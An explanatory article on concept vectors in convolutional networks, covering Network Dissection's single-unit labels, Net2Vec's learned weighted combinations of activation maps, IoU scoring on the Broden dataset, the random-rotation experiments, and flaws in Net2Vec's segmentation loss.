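# Concept vectors in convolutional networks: from single units to weighted combinations of activation maps

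## Activation maps, concept annotations and weighted sums

A concept vector is a list of numbers, one for each filter in a layer of a convolutional neural network, that turns the layer's output into a map of where a concept appears in an image. A concept is a property that people have a name for, such as an object (a dog), a part (a wheel), a material, a texture, a colour or a whole scene. Researchers fit the vectors to human-annotated images after the network has finished training, hoping to learn what its intermediate layers represent.

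An older approach looks at filters one at a time. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) matched single filters to concepts. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) instead learned, for each concept, a weighted combination of all the filters in a layer. It is harder to establish that such a combination is labeled correctly than to find one. A vector labeled "dog" may correspond to dogs or to things that tend to surround them, and in either case the network may not use it.

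### What a convolutional layer puts out

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer has K filters, which are small blocks of learned weights. The layer slides each filter across the output of the layer below and computes one number at each position. In most of these networks, a function called the ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero. For filter k and image x, the result is a grid of numbers with H rows and W columns, called the filter's activation map and written $A_k(x)$. Researchers also use "unit" and "channel" more or less interchangeably for a filter and its output.

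AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier used in much of the early work, has 256 units in its fifth and last convolutional layer. Activation maps at this depth are coarse. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of VGG16, a slightly later classifier, produces maps of 14 by 14. Each position in a map corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels, although its value depends on a much larger patch of the image. GoogLeNet, from the same period, ends with maps of 7 by 7.

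The output of a layer is a block of K × H × W numbers. Slicing it by filter gives K activation maps, while slicing it by position gives H × W lists of K numbers. Each list is a local activation vector, which contains everything the layer computes about one place in the image. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, treat each of these vectors as one sample from a K-dimensional space, so a single photograph run through VGG16 supplies 196 samples. If the photograph shows a dog on a lawn, some are samples of dog and others are samples of lawn, so one image can provide both positive and negative examples of the same concept.

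### Why a weighted sum of maps is a dot product

Take a vector of weights $w = (w_1, \dots, w_K)$ and add up the activation maps, each multiplied by its weight. At row i and column j the sum is

$$S_{ij}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k A_{ijk}(x) = w \cdot a_{ij}(x),$$

where $a_{ij}(x)$ is the local activation vector at that position. The left side is a sum of pictures, the right side is a dot product with the same fixed vector at every position, and they are the same numbers. A toy layer with three units and a grid of 2 by 2 makes this easy to check:

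$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 5 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad w = (1, 2, -1).$$

The weighted sum is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & -1 \\ -1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the top left the local activation vector is (4, 3, 0), and its dot product with w is 4 + 6 − 0 = 10, which matches the value of S there. Suppose the concept occupies the top-left and bottom-right corners. Marking every position where S exceeds 3 picks out exactly these two. No single unit can do this, because the first responds only at the top left, the third responds only in the wrong places, and the second has the same value at the top right as at the bottom right. The negative weight on the third unit removes the false response at the top right.

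Computing the weighted sum $w \cdot a_{ij}$ at each grid position is a 1 by 1 convolution, whose filter covers one position and all K values there. A concept vector is in effect one more such filter on top of a trained network. Doumanoglou and colleagues apply their concept detectors this way, then subtract a threshold b. The activation vectors for which $w \cdot a_{ij} = b$ form a hyperplane perpendicular to w in the K-dimensional space, and the detector classifies the concept as present on only one side of it.

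Fong and Vedaldi point out that choosing a single unit is a special case in which the weight vector has one 1 and zeros everywhere else. For example, w = (0, 1, 0) gives S = $A_2$. Searching for the best single unit tests only K of the infinitely many possible weight vectors. On the images used for fitting, the best combination can never score below the best unit, provided the fitting procedure finds the optimum and both methods can set their thresholds freely. A fair comparison therefore requires held-out images.

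Averaging fits into the same algebra. If one first averages every activation map over its positions (a form of spatial pooling), keeping one number per unit, and then takes the weighted sum, the result equals the average of the map S:

$$\sum_k w_k \left( \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{i,j} A_{ijk} \right) = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{i,j} S_{ij}.$$

In the toy layer, both routes give 3, so a researcher who has fitted w on averages can still use it to draw a map. But the fitting does not ensure that the map is high in the right place, because it used only the map's average.

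### What the annotations supply

Fitting or testing a concept vector requires a probe dataset, which is a set of images annotated with where the concept appears, or at least whether it does. This dataset is used to study the trained network, not to train it. Some annotations are masks, which mark every pixel that belongs to the concept. A mask can be compared with the coarser activation map at each position once both are at the same resolution. Other annotations are labels for the whole image, which are less informative because they don't show where the concept is. With these labels, the natural approach is to pool the activation map over its positions.

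Much of this work uses Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections: ADE, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset. According to slides from the conference talk on *Network Dissection* (2017), it contains 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. The concepts fall into six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Annotation | Average number of images per concept |
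|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | Whole image | 38 |
| Object | 584 | Mask | 491 |
| Part | 234 | Mask | 854 |
| Material | 32 | Mask | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | Whole image | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | Mask | 59,250 |

A program generated the colour masks by giving each pixel one of eleven common colour names. For the other categories, Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least 10 images. A pixel can have several labels at once. In their example, a black pixel that Pascal-Part assigns to the left front leg of a cat has the labels cat, leg and black in Broden.

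The six counts in the table add up to 1,376, which is 179 too many. The code that Bau and colleagues released explains the surplus. Broden keeps one list of names for all categories, and a name can belong to more than one category. When the program must assign a name to a single category, it uses the one in which the name has the largest coverage. ADE uses the same list of names for objects and parts, so a word like "door" could appear both as an object in a room and as part of a car.

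Fong and Vedaldi's counts show which categories contain the repeated names. They dropped 8 scenes that lacked validation images, which left 1,189 concepts, 682 of them with masks. The four categories with masks list 861 entries, and the difference is again 179, so each scene and texture appears only once. Each colour probably does too, because the code adds a suffix to colour names that distinguishes them from all other names. The repeated names must therefore be among the objects, parts and materials.

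### Measuring the overlap of two masks

Thresholding a map, single or weighted, and enlarging it to the size of the annotation gives a predicted mask M. The standard way to compare it with the annotated mask L is intersection over union, or IoU, the area that the two share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}.$$

Intersection over union runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical masks. It is a strict measure, since a prediction that contains the whole object but is twice its size scores only 0.5. For a collection of images, the score also depends, more than one might expect, on how the images are combined. The following example uses three images and the concept "sheep", with areas in pixels.

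| Image | Annotated | Predicted | Shared | Covered together | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sheep | 40 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.40 |
| Small sheep | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Lawn without sheep | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The last column is the per-image IoU. Set IoU sums the intersection and union areas across images before dividing. Over the two images with sheep, it is 20/60, or about 0.33, while the average of the per-image values is 0.20. Images with large areas dominate set IoU, so the complete miss on the small sheep has little effect on it.

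The third image counts only under some definitions. Bau and colleagues sum over all images that have at least one label from the same category as the concept. If someone has labelled the lawn as an object, the sum includes the image and the score falls to 20/100. Fong and Vedaldi sum only over images that contain the concept, so their score stays at 0.33. A vector could respond to every sheepless lawn in Broden without lowering this second score. The two papers' numbers are therefore not directly comparable, and a good set IoU in *Net2Vec* is weak evidence about false alarms in images without the concept.

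The coarse grid also limits the score. If one active position in a 14 by 14 grid marks a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and the object inside it measures 8 by 8, the best possible IoU is 64/256, or 0.25, however well the layer represents the object. This ignores the smoothing from enlargement. Fong and Vedaldi found a similar effect when comparing networks. GoogLeNet's final layer was worse than VGG16's at segmenting concepts, which they attribute to its 7 by 7 grid, while an earlier GoogLeNet layer with a 14 by 14 grid was better than VGG16's final layer.

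### The counting argument

Fong and Vedaldi argue that at least some concepts must be spread over several filters, because a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts that a network may need to interpret a complicated scene. For example, AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, while Broden names 1,197 concepts. If every unit stood for one concept and every concept needed its own unit, more than 900 concepts would have no unit. Bau and colleagues also write that a concept often lines up with a combination of several units, but they measured single units because they wanted to know how far a network separates concepts on its own.

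The argument is weaker as a proof than it looks. Broden lists things that people have names for, and sorting photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the usual training set for these models, may not require many of them. The count also doesn't show how the network encodes concepts, and the 256 units could carry a concept in a pattern that no weighted sum can read.

AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, so its activation space holds at most 256 directions at right angles to one another. If a vector is fitted there for each of the 682 concepts with masks, at least 426 of the vectors must be weighted sums of the others. Weighted combinations of units therefore cannot give every concept a direction orthogonal to all the rest, though the space has room for a great many directions that are nearly orthogonal. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use such non-orthogonal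 directions to represent more features than they have units.

### Decodable, specific, used

Papers on concept vectors make claims of quite different strength, sometimes in the same sentence, and it helps to pull them apart.

The weakest claim is that a concept is linearly decodable, meaning that some weight vector and threshold recover it from the activations. This must hold on images not used to fit them, because in 256 dimensions a hyperplane can separate any 257 points in general position under any labeling. Scenes in Broden have 38 images on average. If we pool each image to one vector, some hyperplane will perfectly separate 38 images of one scene from 38 images of other scenes, regardless of what the network learned and even if the labels are shuffled.

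A second claim is that the vector is specific to its concept. Finding sheep doesn't show this if the sheep in the probe images stand on grass, since a grass vector would succeed as well. A vector can also lack specificity because of its angle to other concept vectors. Doumanoglou and colleagues illustrate this with a detector for "car" and a detector for "red" whose vectors are not at right angles, so that the activations of a car also count as red. Testing for specificity requires images that show the concept without its usual surroundings, such as sheep on a road, or the surroundings without the concept, such as an empty meadow.

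The strongest claim is that the network uses the direction when it computes its answer. Later layers apply their own weights to the activations, so information that an observer can decode may have no effect on the output. Suppose a unit responds only to watermarks, and every filter in the next layer gives that unit a weight of zero. Watermarks are then perfectly decodable and the vector is perfectly specific, but the classification never depends on it. Testing whether the network uses a vector requires altering the activations along it and checking whether the output changes, which IoU cannot show. A network can also use a direction that is not specific to one concept. For example, it might rely heavily on a direction that blends sheep with grass because the two appeared together in its training images.

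## Labelling single units, and whether units are special directions

A single unit is the simplest kind of concept vector. Network Dissection tests each unit in a layer against every concept in Broden and labels the units that pass. Bau and colleagues designed it to need no training. It runs the probe images through the network once to get the activation maps, then compares masks.

### From an activation map to a label

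For unit k the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run every Broden image x through the network and keep the activation map $A_k(x)$.
2. Gather the values from all positions of all these maps, and find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotation by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with weighted averages of the neighbouring values.
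4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. This gives a binary mask for each image.
5. Compute the set IoU between these masks and the annotated masks of each concept, over the images with at least one label from the concept's category.
6. If the best score exceeds 0.04, call the unit a detector and give it the name of that concept.
7. Count the different names in the layer. Ten dog units and one car unit make two "unique detectors".

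Each unit has its own threshold, so a unit with large activations does not get a larger mask than a unit with small ones. In a layer with 14 by 14 maps, Broden's 63,305 images give about 12.4 million values per unit, and the threshold keeps the top 62,000, an average of roughly one grid position per image. A unit that responds to horses, however, will have most of its positions in the few images that contain horses.

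In AlexNet, colours and textures dominate the labels of the first two layers, and more objects and parts appear by the fifth. The labels also depend on the training task. For example, almost none of the units in a network trained to colour black-and-white photographs were colour detectors. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) rank five architectures by their number of unique detectors. ResNet has the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this count may favour large networks, and VGG leads when they divide it by the number of units in the layer.

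### How much overlap an IoU of 0.04 requires

An IoU of 0.04 looks like almost no overlap, but how little depends on the size of the concept. Suppose that, in the images that count, the annotation covers r times the area of the unit's mask, and that a share s of the mask lies on the concept. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{s}{1 + r - s}, \qquad \text{which exceeds } 0.04 \text{ when } s > \frac{1 + r}{26}.$$

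The 0.04 threshold is much harder to meet for large concepts than for small ones. If the unit's mask and the annotated area are the same size, only 8% of the mask has to lie on the concept, and the other 92% could cover anything. If the annotated area is ten times as large as the mask, 42% of the mask has to lie on the concept. At 25 times, a mask that lies entirely on the concept only just reaches the threshold.

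Colours show most clearly how strict the threshold is. Eleven colour names share all the pixels, so the average colour covers about 9% of them, or 18 times the 0.5% that a unit marks. A unit that marked only pixels of that colour would score just 0.055. Apart from small changes in area when the maps are enlarged, a colour covering more than 12.5% of the pixels could never be a unit's label.

A score of 0.04 is still well above chance. If a mask covering 0.5% of the pixels and an annotation covering 1% overlapped only at random, their expected IoU would be about 0.003. But this comparison understates the chance of a lucky match, because Network Dissection picks the best of 1,197 concepts for each unit.

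Zhou and colleagues argue that the tight activation threshold reveals what a unit responds to most selectively. When they varied it from 0.25% to 4%, tighter thresholds missed some objects, while looser ones gave more units general labels such as colours and textures. Two of their units, one for paintings and one for horses, match "brown" best at a loose threshold. Part of this shift comes from the size of the mask, since one covering 4% of the pixels could score up to 0.44 on an average colour, eight times the maximum at 0.5%. But the units do respond to brown, and labels such as "horse" describe only their strongest activations.

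Changes during training also suggest that a label can be narrower than what a unit responds to. When Zhou and colleagues continued training an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on scenes, 117 of the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer changed their label. The old and new concepts were visually similar in all but 8 cases, most often in shape or texture. One unit went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and at times in between, its best label was "white". It may have been responding to something white and textured all along, with dogs as the most common example in ImageNet.

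### Whether people accept the labels

Bau and colleagues checked the names against human judgment using raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They tested units in an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of photographs of 205 kinds of scene. Raters in an earlier study had written short descriptions of each unit from the image patches that activated it most. A unit counted as interpretable if new raters accepted its description. For these units only, raters then saw 15 images with highlighted patches and voted on whether a phrase described most of the patches, without knowing whether a person or Network Dissection had supplied the phrase.

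| Convolutional layer | Interpretable units | Human labels judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The 71% in the fifth layer excludes 62 units for which people had no valid description. If Network Dissection labelled all 62 wrongly, the share for the whole layer would be about 54%. The comparison somewhat favours the human descriptions, because they had already passed one vote before the second group of raters saw them.

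In the fifth layer, raters accepted 75% of the method's labels for object units but only 39% for texture units. They accepted 96% of the human labels for texture units. Textures are hard to name from a fixed list, and Broden has only 47 textures.

This test covers only the images that activate a unit most strongly. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) argue in *CoSy* that, in human evaluations generally, a description's agreement with the most activating images doesn't establish that it fits the rest of the unit's behaviour. For the fifth layer of AlexNet, the test therefore supports most names as descriptions of a unit's strongest responses, but it gives little information about how often the unit responds moderately to other things.

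### Objections to the method and its authors' replies

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben objects that even the best example units in the original paper have an IoU of only about 0.3, and that Bau and colleagues do not explain why they chose a threshold of 0.04. Bau and colleagues do report that a different threshold changes how many units count as detectors but not how the networks rank. This is a good answer for comparing networks, which was their main purpose, but it does not help decide whether a particular unit deserves its label.

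Freiesleben also objects that only a small fraction of the units in ResNet, the best network by this measure, exceed 0.04 for any concept, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. Yet up to 37 units match "airplane", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each concept has its own unit. These units could respond to different views or parts of an airplane, in which case no single one represents the concept. The unmatched concepts are weaker evidence against the idea, since a scene classifier may not need to detect many of them.

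Freiesleben's most serious objection is that Network Dissection tests only one of his two requirements for saying that part of a network represents a concept. It measures whether the part is active when the concept is present, but not whether removing or altering that part changes what the network can do with the concept.

Zhou and colleagues use the labels to explain decisions. They trained a linear classifier on the units' summed activations, then ranked the units by activation times weight. For an image classified as "gardening", units labelled person, arm, plate and potted plant ranked highest. Each product is the unit's exact contribution to the new classifier's score, but it does not establish how the original network makes its decisions.

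The choice of concepts also limits the method, as both papers acknowledge. A unit that responds consistently to something absent from Broden, such as the corner of a room, will still score badly. A unit for the leg of a wooden stool may also score badly, because the nearest concept, "chair", covers a much larger area. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that enlarged maps can be a few pixels out of place, and that the method cannot identify a group of units that represent a concept together. This last limitation is the reason for learning weighted combinations.

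Later methods loosened the restriction on labels. Kopf and colleagues sort them into methods with a fixed list of labels, methods that join labels with logical operators, and methods with an open vocabulary. To test the descriptions, they gave each one to an image generator and measured the probability that a generated image activates the unit more strongly than a control image, so a score of 0.5 is chance. For 50 random units near the end of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average was 0.96 for INVERT, which takes its labels from annotated data, and 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect, which chose from 20,000 common English words and the dataset's own labels. INVERT has an advantage because it selects labels by the same kind of score. The open-vocabulary method MILAN scored 0.44, so a larger vocabulary evidently doesn't make a description accurate. Kopf and colleagues did not test Network Dissection.

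### Are random combinations just as meaningful?

Naming units makes sense only if units differ from other directions in the activation space. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found some evidence that they do not in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Using a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, they compared the held-out images that produced the largest values of a single unit with those that produced the largest values of a random weighted combination of units. In both networks, the images for a random combination seemed to have as much in common as the images for a unit. They concluded that meaning in the higher layers belongs to the space as a whole rather than to individual units.

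Szegedy and colleagues judged this by eye and reported no counts. It is easy to find something in common among handwritten digits because there are only ten classes. The captions also use "or", which lets them fit many sets of digits. One unit is "sensitive to upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and one random direction to "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". Still, the observation is a fair warning about labels based on top images, since the same inspection would have produced labels for random directions.

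To test the claim, Bau and colleagues took the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, again trained on Places205, and applied a random rotation Q to the activation space. After the rotation, each new "unit" is a randomly weighted sum of all 256 original activation maps. Network Dissection can score such a sum exactly as it scores a single map. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a more recent framework for testing labels, explicitly defines a unit as any function of the input that yields one number, including a linear combination of neurons.

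The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. If most directions were equally meaningful, it would have had about as many, though perhaps for different concepts. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and the number of detectors fell as they rotated further. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on ImageNet and on Places365, a similar collection with 365 kinds of scene, and the number dropped for both. It dropped more for the Places network, which had more detectors before rotation.

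They also found that, for the concept "head", the top images of a random combination looked highly consistent, but the combination's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. Top images can therefore make a direction look more specific than it is, which helps to explain the disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues.

The rotation does not impair the network's abilities. If g stands for the later layers and f(x) for the activations, the original network computes g(f(x)). A modified network can multiply the rotated activations Qf(x) by the inverse rotation $Q^T$ before applying g, which gives exactly the same output. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the later layers can learn to use rotated activations without this correction. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy on Places365 and retrained the layers above. Accuracy rose to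 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with the rotated ones.

### Why the rotation does not count against concept vectors

A layer with two units is enough to show what the rotation changes. Suppose the first unit responds to dogs and the second to cars, so the dog vector is (1, 0). Rotate the space clockwise by 45 degrees. The new units compute

$$r_1 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{a_2 - a_1}{\sqrt{2}},$$

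and the same rotation turns the dog vector into (0.71, −0.71).

| What the position contains | Original activations | Rotated activations | Original dog vector gives | Rotated dog vector gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (4, 0) | (2.83, −2.83) | 4 | 4 |
| Car | (0, 4) | (2.83, 2.83) | 0 | 0 |
| Dog in front of a car | (3, 1) | (2.83, −1.41) | 3 | 3 |

The first new unit has the same value in every row, so it cannot distinguish a dog from a car. The second is highest for the car and lowest for the dog. Network Dissection marks only high values, so it could still find a car unit but would no longer find a dog unit. The projection onto the dog vector has not changed at all. This holds for any rotation and any number of units, because

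$$(Qw) \cdot (Qa) = w^T Q^T Q\, a = w \cdot a.$$

Rotation destroys the unit labels, but a concept that some weight vector and threshold could recover before the rotation can be recovered equally well afterwards. The number of nonzero weights the vector needs does change. The dog vector had one and now has two, and after a random rotation of 256 units it would almost certainly have 256.

Random directions are also a weak baseline because the space has so many dimensions. In a 256-dimensional space, the dot product between a random direction and any fixed direction, both of length 1, is typically about 1/16 in size, so the angle between them is close to 86 degrees. If the layer has a good direction for "dog", a random direction will almost always be nearly perpendicular to it, whether the good direction is a single unit or a mixture of forty. The 80% drop is strong evidence that units lie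 closer to concepts than random directions do. The experiment did not test whether a fitted combination would lie closer still, so it does not count against concept vectors.

### Why units might be special

In a purely linear network, no set of axes would have an advantage, because the next layer's weights could undo any rotation. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes the usual explanation for why real networks differ, the "privileged basis" hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, training tends to align independent features with units because functions such as the ReLU act on each unit separately. The paper adds that in many circumstances the learned features do not align perfectly with units.

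In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) make the special role of the axes precise by asking which linear transformations a network could apply before a ReLU and still compensate for after it. The only ones are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. A rotation by 45 degrees fails, as an example with two units shows. Without the rotation, the ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0) and leaves (0, 0) unchanged, so the two points remain distinguishable. If the rotation comes first, (1, −1) becomes (0, −1.41), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0), and no later layer can separate the two points. Bau and colleagues could reverse their rotation without loss because there was no ReLU between the rotation and its inverse.

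If the ReLU aligns concepts with units, rotation should not reduce the number of interpretable units in layers without one. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by repeating the rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. In a normal ResNet-50, each block of layers adds its result to its input and passes the sum through a ReLU. Rotating these outputs reduced the number of interpretable units, as it had in AlexNet. The number did not drop in a ResNet-50 they trained without that final ReLU, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no ReLU at that point.

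The results fit the hypothesis, but the two networks without the ReLU had far fewer units matching a concept before rotation, so they had fewer matches to lose. The hypothesis also doesn't explain the increase in ConvNeXt, since without a preferred basis rotation should make no difference. Still, the experiment makes it unsafe to assume that Bau and colleagues' result holds for architectures that lack a ReLU at the layer of interest.

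Training conditions can also change how well a network's units line up with concepts, even when accuracy is nearly the same. Bau and colleagues trained an AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales the activations at each layer during training. Its accuracy was 50.5%, against 50.0% for the standard version, but it had significantly fewer detectors. They suspect that the rescaling lets the network rotate its axes more easily while it learns.

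Comparing networks trained from different random starting weights also tests whether units are important. If units were the natural features for a task, two such networks should have the same units in a different order and on a different scale. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one small image classifier to the later layers of another and trained only the connection between them. When the connection could only reorder and rescale units, the joined network came within 10 percentage points of the originals' accuracy at all but one layer. With an unrestricted linear connection, it nearly matched them. Much of what the networks share can therefore be found in single units, though some of it appears only in combinations of units.

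*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) compares the effects of deleting units and deleting random directions. It reports that deleting units affects particular classes more selectively, but that the two differ only slightly in their effect on overall accuracy.

### Directions that do better than units

A harder test for units is to compare them with directions chosen to fit the activations. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) did this in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, using an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They averaged each of the layer's 256 activation maps over its positions to get one vector per image, then sorted these vectors into 256 groups with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Each group supplied one direction. To score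 a direction, they took the five images with the highest values along it and measured how similar these looked to one another, using a metric based on a second neural network.

The cluster directions scored higher than both the single units and the directions from several other methods. One of these methods was a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to describe each activation vector with few active features. Klindt and colleagues interpret this as evidence for the superposition hypothesis.

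The evidence is suggestive but indirect. Like Szegedy and colleagues' comparison, it depends on top images, though their similarity is measured with a metric rather than judged by eye. Clustering also groups images with similar activations by design, which gives it an advantage on any measure of image similarity. The metric predicted human judgments only moderately well, and only in early layers, so Klindt and colleagues limited the analysis to one early layer. In a related test, their method's advantage over single units was largest when similarity was defined by colour and smaller when it was defined by class. Most of Broden's labels name objects and scenes, which are closer to classes than to colours.

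## How Net2Vec learns a concept vector

Fong and Vedaldi learn up to two vectors for each concept, one per task. For segmentation, the weighted sum must mark the pixels that belong to the concept. For classification, it must indicate whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. Segmentation covers only the 682 concepts with masks, while classification covers all 1,189. They fit each vector separately, so the vectors for "dog" and "cat" can mark the same pixels.

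Most of the experiments use an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Fong and Vedaldi also fit vectors in late layers of VGG16, GoogLeNet and five AlexNets trained without human labels. They take activations after the ReLU, so none is negative, and they keep the network's own weights fixed.

### Learning to segment

For one concept and one layer, the procedure has five steps.

1. For each unit k, find the same 0.5% threshold $T_k$ as in Network Dissection.
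2. Turn each activation map into a binary map $B_k(x)$, with a 1 wherever $A_k(x) > T_k$ and a 0 elsewhere. Where the value is 1, the unit is "active".
3. Add up the binary maps with one weight per unit, and pass the sum through the sigmoid function σ, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
4. Compare the result, at the size of the annotation, with the annotated mask, and adjust the weights to reduce the mismatch.
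5. On held-out images, mark every pixel where the result exceeds 1/2 and compute the set IoU.

The predicted mask before the final cut is

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\left( \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k B_k(x) \right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Since σ(0) = 1/2, a pixel belongs to the final mask exactly when its weighted sum is positive. The sigmoid makes no difference to this final step, but it provides a smooth quantity to optimize during training.

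Training minimises a weighted cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from yes/no labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \sum_{p} \Big[ \alpha\, L_p \log M_p + (1 - \alpha)(1 - L_p) \log (1 - M_p) \Big].$$

Here N is the number of training images, p runs over the pixels of image x, and $L_p$ is 1 on the concept and 0 elsewhere. The quantity 1 − α is the average share of an image that the concept covers. If a concept covers 10% on average, α is 0.9 and each concept pixel counts nine times as much as a background pixel, so concept and background pixels have about the same total weight.

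Fong and Vedaldi use stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each batch of 64 images. They use a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and a momentum of 0.9, and train for 30 epochs, or passes through the training images. Every training image contains the concept, so the negative examples are the other pixels in the same images. For example, a sheep vector learns to separate sheep from the grass around them, but its training images include no meadows without sheep.

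The paper prints this loss without logarithms, although Fong and Vedaldi call it a binary cross-entropy, which by definition has them. This is probably a misprint, because *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’* includes logarithms in the classification loss. Without them, the pixels with the worst errors would have little effect on training. Suppose a pixel lies on the concept but has a weighted sum of −3, so M is about 0.05. With logarithms, the gradient that raises the sum is proportional to 1 − M, or 0.95. Without them, it is proportional to M(1 − M), or 0.045, which is 21 times smaller.

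Even with logarithms, a lower loss doesn't always mean a higher IoU. Take all the pixels at which the same set of units is active, and let q be the share of them that lie on the concept. If the weights could give this group any value of M, the loss would be lowest at

$$M = \frac{\alpha q}{\alpha q + (1 - \alpha)(1 - q)},$$

which exceeds 1/2 whenever q > 1 − α. For a concept that covers 5% of the average image, the mask would include any group in which more than 5% of the pixels show the concept. But adding a group to the mask raises the set IoU only if q/(1 − q) exceeds the IoU so far. At an IoU of 0.25, more than 20% of the group has to show the concept. Groups between 5% and 20% lower the loss when the mask includes them, and they lower the IoU too.

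Each weight also depends on few observations, because it changes only when the batch has positions where its unit is active. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 13 by 13 maps, and an average unit is active at about 0.5% of the 169 positions, or 0.85 positions per image. Ten training images therefore give an average unit about eight active positions, many of which may fall outside the concept. This makes overfitting likely for rare concepts, and Fong and Vedaldi find it.

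### Why the segmentation vector is not a direction in activation space

The weights in the segmentation vector multiply binary values, so the vector is not, strictly speaking, a direction in the space of raw activations. If a unit's threshold is 10, activations of 10.1 and 50 contribute the same amount, and activations of 0 and 9.9 contribute nothing.

If two units each have a threshold of 10 and a weight of 1, a position belongs to the mask when at least one activation exceeds 10. On a plot of one activation against the other, the boundary is a right-angled corner. If the raw activations were weighted and summed before thresholding, the boundary would be a straight line.

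The learned weights do not carry over to raw activations either. Suppose one unit has a threshold of 3 and another a threshold of 300, and both have a weight of 1. They count equally in the binary sum, but the second would dominate a sum of raw activations. Dividing each activation by its unit's threshold would put the two on a similar scale, but the detector would still differ from the one Fong and Vedaldi trained.

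Binarisation also makes the segmentation vector depend on the network's own units, because each threshold applies to a single unit. An ordinary concept vector works equally well after the activation space is rotated, provided the vector is rotated with it. But if the space were rotated before thresholding, the new units would be active at different positions, and the same concept might be easier or harder to segment. A good segmentation score is therefore only indirect evidence that a concept is linearly decodable from the raw activations.

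### Silent positions and the missing bias

A threshold of 0.5% leaves few units active at any one position, with an average of 256 × 0.005 = 1.28 in a layer of 256 units. The table applies the same calculation to the unit counts Fong and Vedaldi give for their AlexNet, which differs slightly from the version Bau and colleagues used. The last column is the share of positions that would have no active unit if units were active independently.

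| Convolutional layer | Units | Average number active per position | Positions with none active, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 2 | 192 | 0.96 | 38% |
| 3 | 384 | 1.92 | 15% |
| 4 | 256 | 1.28 | 28% |
| 5 | 256 | 1.28 | 28% |

The true shares are probably higher, since units that respond to similar things tend to be active together. In the first layer, 64 units that are each active at 0.5% of positions can cover at most 32% of them, so at least 68% of positions have no active unit.

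At a silent position every term of the sum is zero. M is then exactly 0.5 whatever weights are learned, because the formula has no bias, a constant added to every sum. The mask includes only positions where M is above 0.5, so it misses any part of the concept that falls on a silent position, except near active positions, where enlarging the map spreads positive values outwards.

Because Net2Vec's segmentation has no bias, the vector also cannot require two units to be active together. If two weights have a positive sum, at least one of them is positive, and that unit marks a position by itself unless units with negative weights outweigh it. With a bias of −1.5 and two weights of 1, only positions where both units are active would be marked.

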